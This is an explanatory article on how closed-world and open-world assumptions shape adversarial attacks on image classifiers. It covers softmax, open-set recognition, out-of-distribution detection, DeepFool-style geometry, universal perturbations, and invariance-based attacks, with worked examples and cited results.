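# Closed-world and open-world assumptions in adversarial machine learning, and what each implies for attacker power

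## What closed-world and open-world mean for a classifier

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and gives it a label from a fixed list. Its designers set the list during training, when they supply correctly labeled examples. The closed-world assumption is that every input the program will ever receive belongs to a class on that list. The open-world assumption is that some inputs may belong to classes the training examples didn't cover. Adversarial machine learning studies attackers who craft inputs to make classifiers err. The choice of assumption affects which inputs these attackers can start from and what counts as fooling the classifier.

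The terms come from database logic. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, described the closed-world assumption as "everything that you don't know to be true may be assumed false". Under this assumption, if an airline's records don't show that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, we conclude that it doesn't. Under the open-world assumption, we can't conclude either way, because the records may be incomplete. Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, listed a separate assumption, domain closure, which holds that the individuals in the database are the only ones that exist. Domain closure is the closer parallel to assuming that a classifier's class list is complete, because both are claims about what exists.

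*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) illustrates the closed-world assumption with a model trained on cats and dogs, which implicitly assumes that the world contains no other classes. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images, has ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. *Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) points out that mushrooms are not among them. An ordinary CIFAR-10 model given a picture of a mushroom will still return one of the ten labels, because it has no other output.

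### Why the probabilities leave no room for "something else"

The last step of a typical neural classifier explains this. For each known class the network computes a score, called a logit, which can be any real number. A function called softmax then converts the logits z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

K is the number of known classes. The probabilities are all positive and sum to one, and the classifier returns the label with the highest probability.

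If the mushroom produces a logit of 3 for "frog" and 0 for each of the other nine classes, "frog" receives 20.1/29.1, or 69%, since exp(3) is about 20.1. If we subtract 8 from every logit, "frog" has −5 and the rest have −8, but the numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor, so "frog" still receives 69%. Softmax depends only on the differences between the logits, not on their overall level. An image that looks slightly like a frog and even less like anything else can therefore receive the same probabilities as a good picture of a frog.

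*SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) makes the closed-world assumption explicit in its notation. It writes the classifier's output as p(y | x, y ∈ C), the probability of label y given the input x and given that the true label is in the known set C. That second condition is false for any input whose true label is outside C. In the paper's example, a diagnostic tool trained on five skin diseases may label a sixth as one of the five.

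An unfamiliar input sometimes produces a flat output, with 10% for each class, but a blurry dog can too. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that doubt about which known label applies differs from doubt about whether any of them applies. A cat-dog classifier may label an airplane with high confidence if the airplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs, because training didn't require it to learn what distinguishes airplanes from animals. In one demonstration, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network's internal features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats. A standard detector that measures distance in those features scored 0.537 on AUROC, which measures how well a score separates two groups, with 0.5 being guessing and 1 being perfect.

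Confidence does carry some information, though. In a comparison by Sehwag and colleagues, CIFAR-10 models had a mean confidence of 0.99 on images from the dataset and 0.53 on unaltered images from elsewhere. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits, tested it on pictures of clothing, and got an AUROC of 0.97 from the spread of the output probabilities alone. That is a good result, but on an easy problem, and a few garments still received very low uncertainty, which makes them the kind of input an attacker would look for.

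### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a classifier gives it a wrong label. Sehwag and colleagues write the standard problem this way. Take a starting input x and a target label T, and find an altered input x̃ such that

f(x̃) = T, with d(x̃, x) < ε

where f is the classifier and d measures the distance between two inputs. The number ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The distance usually comes from a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. One common norm records the largest change to any single pixel; another takes the ordinary Euclidean length of all the pixel changes together.

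This is a targeted attack, because the attacker picks the label. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label counts as a success. Targeted attacks are harder, because producing the chosen wrong label would also count as a success in an untargeted attack, while an untargeted attack can succeed without producing that label.

To find x̃, attackers replace the all-or-nothing condition f(x̃) = T with a smooth loss, such as one that falls as the probability of T rises. They then take many small steps that reduce the loss while staying within the budget. How they compute those steps depends on their access. A white-box attacker has the full model, its defences, and the training and test data, and can calculate the slope of the loss directly. The black-box attacker that Sehwag and colleagues consider can only submit inputs and read the output probabilities, so it has to estimate the slope from them.

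*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, calls this norm-bounded setting a "toy game", useful for basic research but a poor model of real security problems. It recommends making ε as large as possible without changing the true class, because a picture of a cat, changed enough, becomes a picture of a dog, and "dog" is then the right answer. The attacker in this game starts with a clean test image, which is already an assumption about the world.

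### Three assumptions that share a name

Which assumption, exactly? Authors who write "closed world" can mean any of three things.

Closed-world classification can involve three assumptions. The first is that the class list is complete: all training and test samples come from a fixed set of k classes. Zhang, Liu and Suen (2020) use "closed world" in this sense in *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition*. The second is that training and test data follow the same distribution, meaning that the same process generates both. Zhang and colleagues list this as a separate assumption, but Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and Sehwag and colleagues call it "closed world". The third is that the classifier must choose a class and cannot abstain. This assumption often accompanies the first without being stated, because softmax divides the whole input space among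 the known classes, as Zhang and colleagues observe.

Each of the three can hold while the other two fail:

| Case | Is the class list complete? | Do test data follow the training distribution? | Must the system pick a known label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat-dog model trained on photographs sorts drawings of cats and dogs, and may answer "don't know" | Yes | No | No |
| A five-disease skin tool meets a rare sixth disease at the clinic that supplied its training data, and may refer the patient to a doctor | No | Yes | No |
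| A CIFAR-10 model with no way to abstain receives a mushroom | No | No | Yes |

In the middle row, a disease can be missing from the list even though the clinic's patients haven't changed, because a training set is a finite sample. Suppose the sixth disease affects one patient in 10,000 and the designers collect 5,000 patients at random. The chance that none of them has it is 0.9999 to the power 5,000, or about 61%. More data would shrink that chance, so the same-distribution assumption makes a complete list more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

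Forced choice, the third column, is a design decision, while completeness and distribution are facts about the world the classifier works in, which its designers can get wrong. For example, a classifier for handwritten postcodes has a class for each of the ten digits, but it may still be better to let it leave a smudge unlabelled if it could be a 4 or a 9.

The second sense, the same-distribution assumption, is difficult to apply to attacks. Taken literally, it rules out attackers altogether, because an altered image no longer comes from the process that generated the training data. Yang and colleagues count adversarial examples as a form of covariate shift, a change in what inputs look like while the set of labels stays the same. Sehwag and colleagues call an attack closed-world if its starting image comes from the training distribution, and contrast this with their own attacks, which start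 from images outside it. Below, "closed world" means only that the class list is complete, and the other two assumptions are referred to by description.

### Rejecting, learning and detecting

Open-set recognition is one of several names for research on classifiers that face unseen classes. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues gave the first formal definition of it in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). They distinguished classification, which sorts inputs among a given set of classes, from recognition, which picks out some known classes from a much larger space of unknown things. In recognition, they wrote, "labeling something new, novel, or unknown should always be a valid outcome". An open-set system must therefore label inputs from known classes correctly and reject the rest.

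They also proposed a measure of how open a problem is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

Target classes are the ones the system has to identify. If the same ten classes are used for training, as targets, and for testing, openness is zero. Adding twenty unseen classes to the test raises it to 1 − √(20/40), about 29%. The formula depends only on the number of classes, so adding twenty unfamiliar kinds of truck to a CIFAR-10 problem gives the same openness as adding twenty kinds of mushroom, although the trucks are surely harder to reject.

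Their second idea, open space risk, is more useful for explaining where errors come from. For the label "dog", it is the fraction of the region given that label, by volume, that lies far from any training example. A linear classifier that separates dogs from other animals with a plane labels everything on one side "dog", however distant. Most of that half-space contains no dogs, and an unseen raccoon can easily fall in it. Scheirer and colleagues defined open-set recognition as minimising open space risk together with the error on known data.

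The two goals pull against each other. Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, proved that for a family of scores that fall with distance from the training data, some cutoff brings open space risk down to zero. They add that at that cutoff the system may generalise hardly at all, so it could reject new pictures of dogs along with the raccoon. The proof also doesn't cover a cutoff on softmax probabilities, which need not fall as an input moves away from the training data. (OpenMax, a later method, tries to repair that.)

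The same paper introduced open-world recognition, in which a system learns new classes as well as rejecting unknown inputs. The system first marks novel inputs as unknown. Someone (a human, in the paper's version) then labels the collected unknowns, and the system adds the new classes without retraining from scratch. *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (2020) treats open-set methods as only one component of an open-world learner, because they put all unknowns into a single reject class.

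Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the third name, and the broadest. An OOD input comes from a different source than the training data. A detector scores each input and compares the score with a threshold to decide whether the input is familiar, without naming a class. Designers often place the detector in front of an ordinary classifier so that only inputs above the threshold receive a label, which makes the result hard to tell from open-set recognition. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) attributes the main difference between the two to how researchers set up their benchmarks. An open-set benchmark might use six of the ten handwritten digits for training and hold back the other four, while an OOD benchmark often takes its unfamiliar inputs from a different dataset.

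Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, reports "open world machine learning" as another name for open-set recognition, and Valdenegro-Toro treats "open set" and "open world" as synonyms. Authors also disagree about what counts as OOD. Sehwag and colleagues require the input to belong to a class outside the training labels, while Valdenegro-Toro also includes dogs of a breed missing from the training photographs. The choice of definition matters because "dog" is the correct label for an unfamiliar breed, and rejecting that input is at best overcautious, whereas "dog" is wrong for the mushroom at any confidence.

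### The four parts of attacker power

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) asks what an attacker may do and where the attacker may start. In the strictest version of the game, the attacker receives a random draw from the data distribution and may only make changes that nobody can notice. In looser versions, the attacker can submit any input as long as it looks real to a person or carries some required content. Two attackers with the same budget and model access can therefore differ greatly in what they can do. It helps to compare closed and open worlds on four other factors while holding budget and access fixed.

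The choice between closed-world and open-world assumptions affects which inputs an attacker can start from and which changes to them are useful. The attacker may have to start with an image from a known class, or may also be allowed to start with an image of something else, such as a mushroom, or with noise. A change is useful if it moves the input towards the outcome the attacker wants. When the class list is complete, that means raising one known class's score relative to another's. If the system also judges familiarity, making an input look more or less familiar can be useful too.

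The third part is the success condition, which depends on the starting image. If the image shows a cat, the attacker can aim for any wrong label. If it shows a mushroom, a CIFAR-10 model that must choose a label is wrong before the attacker changes anything, because CIFAR-10 has no mushroom class. The attack therefore needs a more specific goal, such as a label the attacker has chosen. The fourth part is the set of answers the defender allows the system to give. If the system can answer "don't know", the attacker with the mushroom has to avoid that answer as well as obtain the chosen label, while another attacker may only want the system to reject a clear picture of a cat.

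## Which directions can change the answer when the class list is complete

An attacker who starts with a picture of a cat and faces a complete list of classes can change the answer in only one way, by making some wrong class outscore "cat". For a linear classifier, it's possible to work out exactly which changes do this and how large they have to be. A linear classifier gives class k the score

f_k(x) = w_k · x + b_k

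Here x is the input as a list of numbers (the pixel values, for an image), w_k is a list of weights of the same length, and b_k is a constant. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

### The distance to each wrong answer

Suppose the classifier answers y, and the attacker adds a change r to the input. The lead of y over another class k becomes

f_y(x + r) − f_k(x + r) = [f_y(x) − f_k(x)] − (w_k − w_y) · r

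The attacker has to bring this lead down to zero, so (w_k − w_y) · r must be at least as large as the original lead. Among all changes of the same Euclidean length, the one that points along w_k − w_y makes this product largest. This is the class-difference direction, in which class k gains fastest on class y. The shortest change that removes the lead therefore has length

distance to class k = (f_y(x) − f_k(x)) / ‖w_y − w_k‖

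where the double bars stand for Euclidean length. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, gave this solution and a picture to go with it. The inputs that receive the answer y fill a polyhedron, a region with flat sides, and the best untargeted attack goes straight to the nearest side.

There are K − 1 class-difference directions from y, one for each wrong class. The difference between the weight vectors of any two wrong classes j and k is a combination of these directions, because w_j − w_k = (w_j − w_y) − (w_k − w_y). A change at right angles to all K − 1 directions therefore leaves every score difference and every softmax probability unchanged. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. A linear classifier with ten classes responds to changes in at most nine dimensions of that space, and changes confined to the remaining dimensions,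 of which there are at least 3,063, have no effect on its answer.

A small example makes this concrete. Take three classes, inputs of three numbers, and constants b_k of zero:

| Class | Weights | Score at (2, 1, 0) | Distance from (2, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | current answer |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 |
| 3 | (−1, −1, 0) | −3 | 5/√5 ≈ 2.24 |

To get class 2, the attacker moves along (−1, 1, 0) to (1.5, 1.5, 0), where classes 1 and 2 tie. Any further step in that direction makes class 2 the answer. To get class 3, the attacker moves along (−2, −1, 0) until slightly past (0, 0, 0), where all three classes tie.

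The attacker can change (2, 1, 0) to (2, 1, 1000) without changing any score, because all three weight lists have a 0 in third place. If they all had a 5 there instead, the same change would raise all three scores by 5,000, and the answer would still be class 1. The third coordinate is therefore no use to an attacker when the class list is complete, although an unseen class could differ from the known ones in that coordinate.

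The formula gives the distance at which class k's score equals class y's. For a targeted attack, this is only a lower limit, because another class may score higher than both at that point. From (2, 1.5, 0), the formula gives a distance of 2.46 for class 3, but class 2 has the highest score at the resulting point, (−0.2, 0.4, 0). The attacker needs a change of 2.5 to get class 3.

The best change also depends on how the budget defines the size of a change. If it limits the largest change to any single number, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show that the attacker should change every number with a nonzero weight difference by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of that difference. The sum of the absolute weight differences then replaces the Euclidean length in the formula. In the example, class 2 is then 0.5 away and class 3 is 1.67 away, and changing the third coordinate still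 doesn't affect the answer.

### Why there can be more than K − 1 successful directions

An attack can succeed without following a class-difference direction. In the example, an attacker who can change only the first number can move from (2, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 0), and one who can change only the second can move to (2, 2, 0). Classes 1 and 2 tie at both points. Each move has length 1, compared with 0.71 along the class-difference direction. In general, the distance needed along another direction is the shortest distance divided by the cosine of the angle between that direction and the class difference. The attack works if this distance is within the attacker's budget.

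The two moves are at right angles to each other, yet both succeed by helping class 2 against class 1. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, proved how many such directions there can be. Let g be the direction an attacker would ideally follow, in a space of d dimensions, and let α be a number between 0 and 1. The largest possible number of mutually orthogonal directions that each make an angle with g whose cosine is at least α is

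k = min(⌊1/α²⌋, d)

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. The proof is short. By Pythagoras, the squared cosines between g and any set of orthogonal directions add up to at most 1. If each is at least α², there can't be more than 1/α² of them. To reach that number, turn k perpendicular axes so that g makes the same angle with all of them, which gives each a cosine of 1/√k.

An attacker whose budget is three times the shortest distance to the boundary can reach it along any direction whose cosine with the class difference is at least 1/3. Nine such directions can be mutually orthogonal if the input has at least nine dimensions. This holds even for a linear classifier with two classes, which has only one class-difference direction. When the nine are orthogonal, a third of each step's length lies along the class difference, and the component orthogonal to it doesn't affect the difference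 between the two class scores.

This explains a measurement that would otherwise seem to contradict the limit of K − 1. Tramèr and colleagues attacked networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in ten classes, so K − 1 is 9. They used a Euclidean budget ε of 5. For g they used the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which points in the direction where the loss rises fastest. If a misclassification needs the loss to rise by γ, the right value of α is γ/(ε‖g‖) (the paper prints this fraction upside down). They tried several values of γ for each image and kept the one that produced the most successful directions. On a fully connected network they found an average of 44.28 orthogonal directions per image, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable images. On a convolutional network, the usual design for images, the average was 15.18.

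On a linear classifier, 44 such directions would mean a budget about 6.6 times the shortest distance, because 6.6 is roughly the square root of 44. So the count reflects how large the budget is, not how many independent ways there are to change the scores. Another of their experiments fits this reading. They searched a smooth variant of the fully connected network for a second attack direction at right angles to the best one. The best candidate didn't fool the network, and this method found only one direction per image.

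A similar trade-off holds when the budget limits the change to each pixel. In an appendix, *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) constructs k orthogonal patterns that change every pixel by the same amount, up or down. Each pattern's alignment with the signs of the gradient is 1/√k of the best pattern's.

### Following the directions through a deep network

A deep network's scores are nearly linear close to any given image, so the gradient of each score can stand in for the weights w_k there. DeepFool, the attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built on this idea, computes all the scores and gradients at the current image and uses the distance formula to find the nearest wrong class. It then steps to the point where the linear approximation puts the boundary. The gradients are slightly different there, so it recomputes them and steps again, repeating until the label changes. Finally,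 it lengthens the total change by 2%, because the steps tend to end on the boundary rather than beyond it. The method is greedy and can miss the shortest change, so the distances it finds are upper limits on the shortest distance.

These distances are small. The average change was 11% to 20% of the image's Euclidean length on MNIST, 2.3% to 3.0% on CIFAR-10, and 0.19% to 0.27% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For one CIFAR-10 network, a single step along the signs of the gradient needed a change of 12% to cause errors on 90% of images, while DeepFool's changes averaged 2.3%. Part of that gap arises because the comparison used Euclidean length, whereas sign steps suit a limit on the change to each pixel.

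How much do the directions vary from image to image? Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, ran a comparison that gives some idea. They attacked VGG-16, an ImageNet network, and allowed each pixel value to change by at most 10/255 of its full range. They started with the linear recipe, computed separately around each image, and then replaced parts of it with cruder versions:

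| How they chose the direction | Success on VGG-16 |
|---|---|
| Towards the nearest wrong class, computed at each image | 99.43% |
| Towards the average of all wrong classes, computed at each image | 96.23% |
| Towards the average of all wrong classes, computed once per class | 46.00% |

Aiming at the average wrong class instead of the nearest one weakened the attack only slightly, but using one direction for a whole class weakened it much more. That direction was computed by removing the network's nonlinear steps and multiplying the remaining weights together, so the drop to 46% reflects a crude approximation as well as real variation between images. Still, 46% is far above the 8% to 10% reported for random changes of the same size, so some of what the linear formula describes holds across large parts of the input space.

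### Accuracy and attacks depend on the same directions

In a linear classifier, the few directions an attacker can use are also the only ones the classifier uses to tell classes apart. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, asked whether deep networks behave the same way. For each class, they used DeepFool to find points on the boundary between that class and the closest other class. They measured how strongly the boundary curves in different directions near those points and averaged the results over many images. Curvature matters because a line from an image in a flat direction can run alongside the boundary without ever crossing it, while in a strongly curved direction the boundary bends into the line's path.

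Most directions were flat, and moving an image along them had practically no effect on the scores, even over long distances. They are the deep network's counterpart to the third coordinate in the example. Moving along the curved directions had a strong and surprisingly uniform effect. On a CIFAR-10 network, adding a faint diamond pattern to a picture of a deer changed the answer to "frog", as it did for most other images. Subtracting the pattern also produced "frog". A linear score can't behave like that, because a score that rises in one direction must fall in the opposite one. The network seems to respond to how much of the pattern is present, whatever its sign. Jetley and colleagues suggest that this may come from natural photographs, where a bird is still a bird whether it is darker or lighter than the sky.

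To see whether the networks also relied on these directions for ordinary images, they kept only each image's components along a chosen set of directions. In many cases, accuracy came close to its normal level with a fairly small number of the most curved directions, but not with the flattest ones. They also restricted DeepFool to chosen sets of directions, and it found small changes only when the set included the ones the network used for classification.

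This affects defences that try to remove the vulnerable directions, such as shrinking an image and enlarging it again, which discards fine detail and much of an attacker's change. Jetley and colleagues tested this defence on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with the network AlexNet. They designed the changes to fool the unprotected network, where the changes averaged about 0.24% of the image's length as a vector, and then tried the same changes at five and ten times that strength.

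| Size after shrinking (pixels per side) | Accuracy on clean images | Labels changed, original attack | Attack × 5 | Attack × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no shrinking) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.80% | 32.75% | 94.35% | 97.65% |
| 100 | 48.10% | 41.65% | 74.80% | 88.30% |

Shrinking to 200 pixels is a weaker defence than the third column suggests, because the attacks were designed for a different system. It blocks two thirds of them for a loss of two points in accuracy, but making them stronger restored most of their effect. At ten times the original strength, they were still only about 1.5% to 2% of the image's length. An attacker who knows about the shrinking can do better still by running DeepFool on the directions that survive it. Jetley and colleagues report that this works as well as the original attack.

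They conclude that a network can't gain robustness by suppressing its response to these directions without losing accuracy. The experiments support that for this kind of defence, but they don't show that every accurate network must be this easy to attack. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images with their correct labels, changes the geometry. Gupta and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with the same ten classes, one trained normally and one adversarially. For each network, they collected successful attacks on many images and found the five directions that best summarised them. A random change built from its five directions fooled the normal network 36% of the time and the adversarially trained one 1.7%. They also fitted flat surfaces to 81 boundaries between pairs of classes. By their measure, 38 of the boundaries were close to flat in the normal network and none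 were in the adversarially trained one.

### One change that works on many images

The diamond pattern that makes a network label most images as frogs is a universal adversarial perturbation, a single change that fools a network on a large share of inputs. An attacker can compute it once and add it to every input. Gupta and colleagues' method computes such a change for each class from the network's weights, without training images. On five ImageNet networks, it changed the answer for 34% to 52% of images, and changes computed on one network often worked on another. The attacker has to know an image's starting class, unless the goal is to prevent one particular answer, such as "inappropriate image".

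Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2019) proved in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* that, for linear classifiers and a simple kind of two-layer network, some directions fool many classifiers on many inputs at once. How often directions transfer between networks varies a great deal with the architecture. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments, about 25 of the 44 directions they found on the fully connected network also fooled a second one, compared with about 2 of 15 for convolutional networks.

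Universal changes also tend to push images into a small number of classes, whatever the images show. Jetley and colleagues explain that each direction is linked to a particular class, so a fixed change moves most images into the same few classes. A universal attack takes little computation, but it gives the attacker less choice over which class the model assigns.

*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) analyzes when a single change, or changes within a small set of directions, will make a classifier mislabel many inputs. It considers two classes and an attacker who can only move within a subspace V, the set of all combinations of some chosen directions. For each input, the analysis scales the gradient of the classifier's score to length 1 and measures how much of it lies within V. If V is at right angles to the gradient, moving within V brings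 the input no closer to the boundary, to a linear approximation. If the part of the scaled gradient within V has length α, the attacker can reach the boundary with a budget of about 1/α times the shortest distance to it. A subspace is therefore useful against many inputs if it contains a large part of most of their gradients. When the gradients at different inputs point in similar directions, a subspace of a few dimensions is enough.

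Another of their theorems shows that the count of K − 1 depends on the scores being linear, as well as on the class list being complete. Suppose a two-class classifier gives one of its answers only inside a bounded region, such as a ball, and the inputs are spread evenly through that region. In many dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. A single change in a randomly chosen direction will then push almost every input out, even if the change is shorter than a typical input by a factor of about √d, which is 28 for an MNIST image with 784 numbers. A linear classifier with two classes has one useful direction, but here almost any direction works, because the boundary surrounds the inputs. Real images aren't spread evenly, so the theorem doesn't establish how real networks behave.

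### Attacks on part of the input

Sometimes an attacker controls only part of the input, such as one sensor out of several or a limited set of pixels. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, measured how much this matters when chance decides which part. They found that success depends on the budget and on the number of available dimensions through a single quantity:

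ε × (dim V / dim X)^(1/q)

X is the whole input space, V is the subspace the attacker can use, and q depends on how the size of the attacker's change is measured. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the change, q is 2. If it limits the change to each pixel, q is 1.

The formula follows from the linear case. Restricting the attacker to V replaces the weights in the distance formula with their component in V. If V consists of randomly chosen pixel values, this component has on average a fraction dim V / dim X of the total squared weight, so its length is roughly √(dim V / dim X) times that of the full weight vector. If the limit is on the change to each pixel value, the distance depends instead on the sum of the absolute weights, which shrinks in proportion to the number of pixel values in V.

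Godfrey and colleagues tested this on a ResNet50, a standard ImageNet network with 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 input numbers. They attacked 10,000 images with subspaces of many sizes and budgets. When they rescaled the budgets by the formula, the success curves for different subspaces almost coincided. Success fell sharply only when the attacker's subspace had fewer than about 10% of the input's dimensions.

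An attacker who controls a random 1% of the input, or about 1,505 numbers, needs ten times the Euclidean budget to do as well as one who controls everything. With a limit on each pixel, the attacker needs 100 times the budget. If changing every pixel by 4/255 of its range was enough with full control, the attacker would now need 400/255, which is more than the difference between black and white. The formula doesn't account for that maximum. With a Euclidean budget the attack can still be practical, and Dohmatob and colleagues cite an earlier ImageNet attack that succeeded more than 98.6% of the time while changing as few as 1,665 random coordinates.

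The same arithmetic explains why random noise rarely fools a network that a deliberate attack fools easily. With 150,528 input dimensions, a change in a single random direction has to be roughly 388 times as long as the shortest change that works. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, DeepFool's changes averaged 0.19% of the image's length, so a random change would have to be about three quarters of that length.

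Chosen directions are far better at changing the answer than random ones. In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, Johnson and Rim (2026) looked for good directions in the structure of networks made of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network is exactly linear as long as no unit switches between on and off. Johnson and Rim rewrote the effect of the switching so that each nonlinear layer contributes one direction in the input space, computed from the weights and from which units are on. These directions differ from image to image.

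They then attacked an MNIST network with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, limiting each change to 10% of the image's length. The attacks succeeded on 28.01% of images. When they removed the part of each attack that lay in their small subspace, success fell to 9.20%, whereas removing a random subspace of the same size lowered it only to 25.42%. This suggests that the attacks depend largely on the small subspace, though about a third as many still succeeded without it. Moving images directly along the individual directions, by up to three times the original limit, succeeded only 7.79% of the time, compared with about 1.9% for random directions. Their evidence comes only from MNIST, and they don't claim it carries over to larger images.

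### How small an attack can be

The distance to another class depends on the predicted class's lead over it and how fast the attacker can reduce that lead. The number of classes doesn't appear in the formula. In the three-class example, moving the input from (2, 1, 0) to (1.01, 1, 0) cuts the distance to class 2 from 0.71 to 0.007, with the same classes and weights.

Image resolution seems to have a strong influence. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) kept the images and classes fixed and varied only the number of pixels. They reduced three collections (vegetable seeds, food, and pictures from ten image generators) to four sizes each, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400, and trained 192 networks, many of them with defences. Attacks generally became easier as the images grew. For a seed classifier built on CLIP,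 a widely used image model, the average squared change per pixel value enough to fool it on 90% of images fell from 1.74 to 0.17 millionths.

That is a tenfold drop, but the total Euclidean length of the change rose from about 0.15 to 0.29 because the larger images have 39 times as many numbers. Relative to the length of the image, it fell by a factor of about three. Attacks therefore became harder to see, but an attacker limited to changes of a fixed Euclidean length would have done worse on the larger images.

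The cause is unclear. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the images of each class occupied a tiny part of the input space, and that this part shrank rapidly as resolution increased. This contradicts a condition of one popular explanation, which holds that in many dimensions almost every point lies close to the edge of its region if each class's images are spread widely through the space. With the measured values, the best-known theorem of this kind predicts nothing. The researchers leave open whether the trend comes from the images or the network design.

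They also compared untargeted attacks with attacks that had to produce a particular label. In the three-class example, the choice of target matters a lot because class 3 is more than three times as far away as class 2. In their experiments, targeted attacks had to move the input only slightly farther than untargeted ones, and the difference shrank as resolution increased. An attacker who can fool a high-resolution classifier can therefore usually choose which wrong label it gives by moving the input slightly farther.

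A complete class list thus limits the wrong answers an attack can produce. An attacker who alters a picture of a cat can get a CIFAR-10 classifier to return one of only nine wrong labels. But the list doesn't set a minimum size for the change needed to produce one.

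## What an attacker gains when unseen classes exist

If a CIFAR-10 classifier can also be shown objects outside its ten classes, such as mushrooms, an attacker can start with an input that has no correct label on the list, or turn a cat into one. The classifier itself is unchanged. It has the same ten labels, and the same changes to an input raise one label's score over another's.

### Four ways to get a wrong answer

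An attacker can produce a wrong answer by changing the classifier's output or by changing what the input really shows.

| Move | The attacker succeeds if | Possible when the class list is complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Known to known | A picture of a cat gets another known label, such as "dog" | Yes |
| Unseen to known (false familiarity) | A picture of a mushroom gets a known label, often one the attacker chose | No |
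| Known to rejected (false novelty) | A picture of a cat gets the answer "don't know" | Yes, if the system can abstain |
| Change of true class | The altered picture shows something else, but the answer stays the same | Yes, between known classes; a change into an unseen class needs an incomplete list |

*Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the names "false familiarity" and "false novelty". False novelty usually denies service, as when a face-recognition lock rejects its owner. It can also affect a system with a complete class list. If a postcode reader is allowed to leave a smudge unlabelled, an attacker can try to make it leave a clear 4 unlabelled.

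### The three-class example with an unseen class

In the earlier example, the three scores are the input's first number, its second number, and the negative of their sum, so the third number doesn't affect them. Suppose another class, missing from training, contains every input whose third number is 3 or more.

An attacker can start with the input (2, 1, 0), which belongs to class 1, and add (0, 0, 3). The result, (2, 1, 3), belongs to the unseen class, but the classifier still gives it scores of 2, 1 and −3. The softmax probabilities are also unchanged, so no check on the classifier's outputs can distinguish the two inputs.

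An unseen object at (0.1, 0, 5) has scores of 0.1, 0 and −0.1, so a forced-choice classifier labels it class 1 before anyone alters it. To get class 2 instead, the attacker needs a change of just over 0.1/√2, or about 0.07, compared with 0.71 from (2, 1, 0). Getting class 3 takes a change of about 0.09, compared with 2.24. Training tends to push apart the scores of known examples, but not those of objects outside the training set, and some of these objects will lie where the classes nearly tie. Others will be much harder to move, such as the object at (2, 1, 3), which is as far from classes 2 and 3 as (2, 1, 0) is. Unseen classes therefore let the attacker succeed with very small changes from some starting points, but not from all of them.

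Letting the classifier abstain changes these distances. Suppose it answers "don't know" whenever its highest probability is below 70%. The object at (0.1, 0, 5) has a highest probability of 37%, so the classifier rejects it, and the attacker now needs a change of about 1.1 to get it accepted as class 2. But (2, 1, 0), a genuine member of class 1, has a highest probability of only 73%, so a change of about 0.1 is enough to get it rejected. The classifier still accepts (2, 1, 3), whose highest probability is also 73%.

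### When ignoring a direction is a mistake

A classifier should ignore many changes to an image, such as dimmer light in a photo of a cat. But ignoring a direction in image space is harmless only if no other category lies along it, and the training data can't rule out categories it doesn't contain. Jetley and colleagues found that most directions have almost no effect on a deep network's scores, which leaves a lot of room for unseen categories to lie along them.

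Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed how much an image can change without affecting the classifier's scores. They built an invertible network, whose input can be reconstructed exactly from its output. A few of its outputs (10 for MNIST, 1,000 for ImageNet) serve as the logits, and the classifier ignores the rest. They combined the logits from one image with the remaining outputs from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image but had exactly the logits of the first. This method could give almost any image the content of another class without changing any class probability.

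The network was nearly as accurate on ImageNet as VGG19, a standard design, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 28.7%. A search for images with nearly matching logits also revealed the same failure in ResNet152, an ordinary network.

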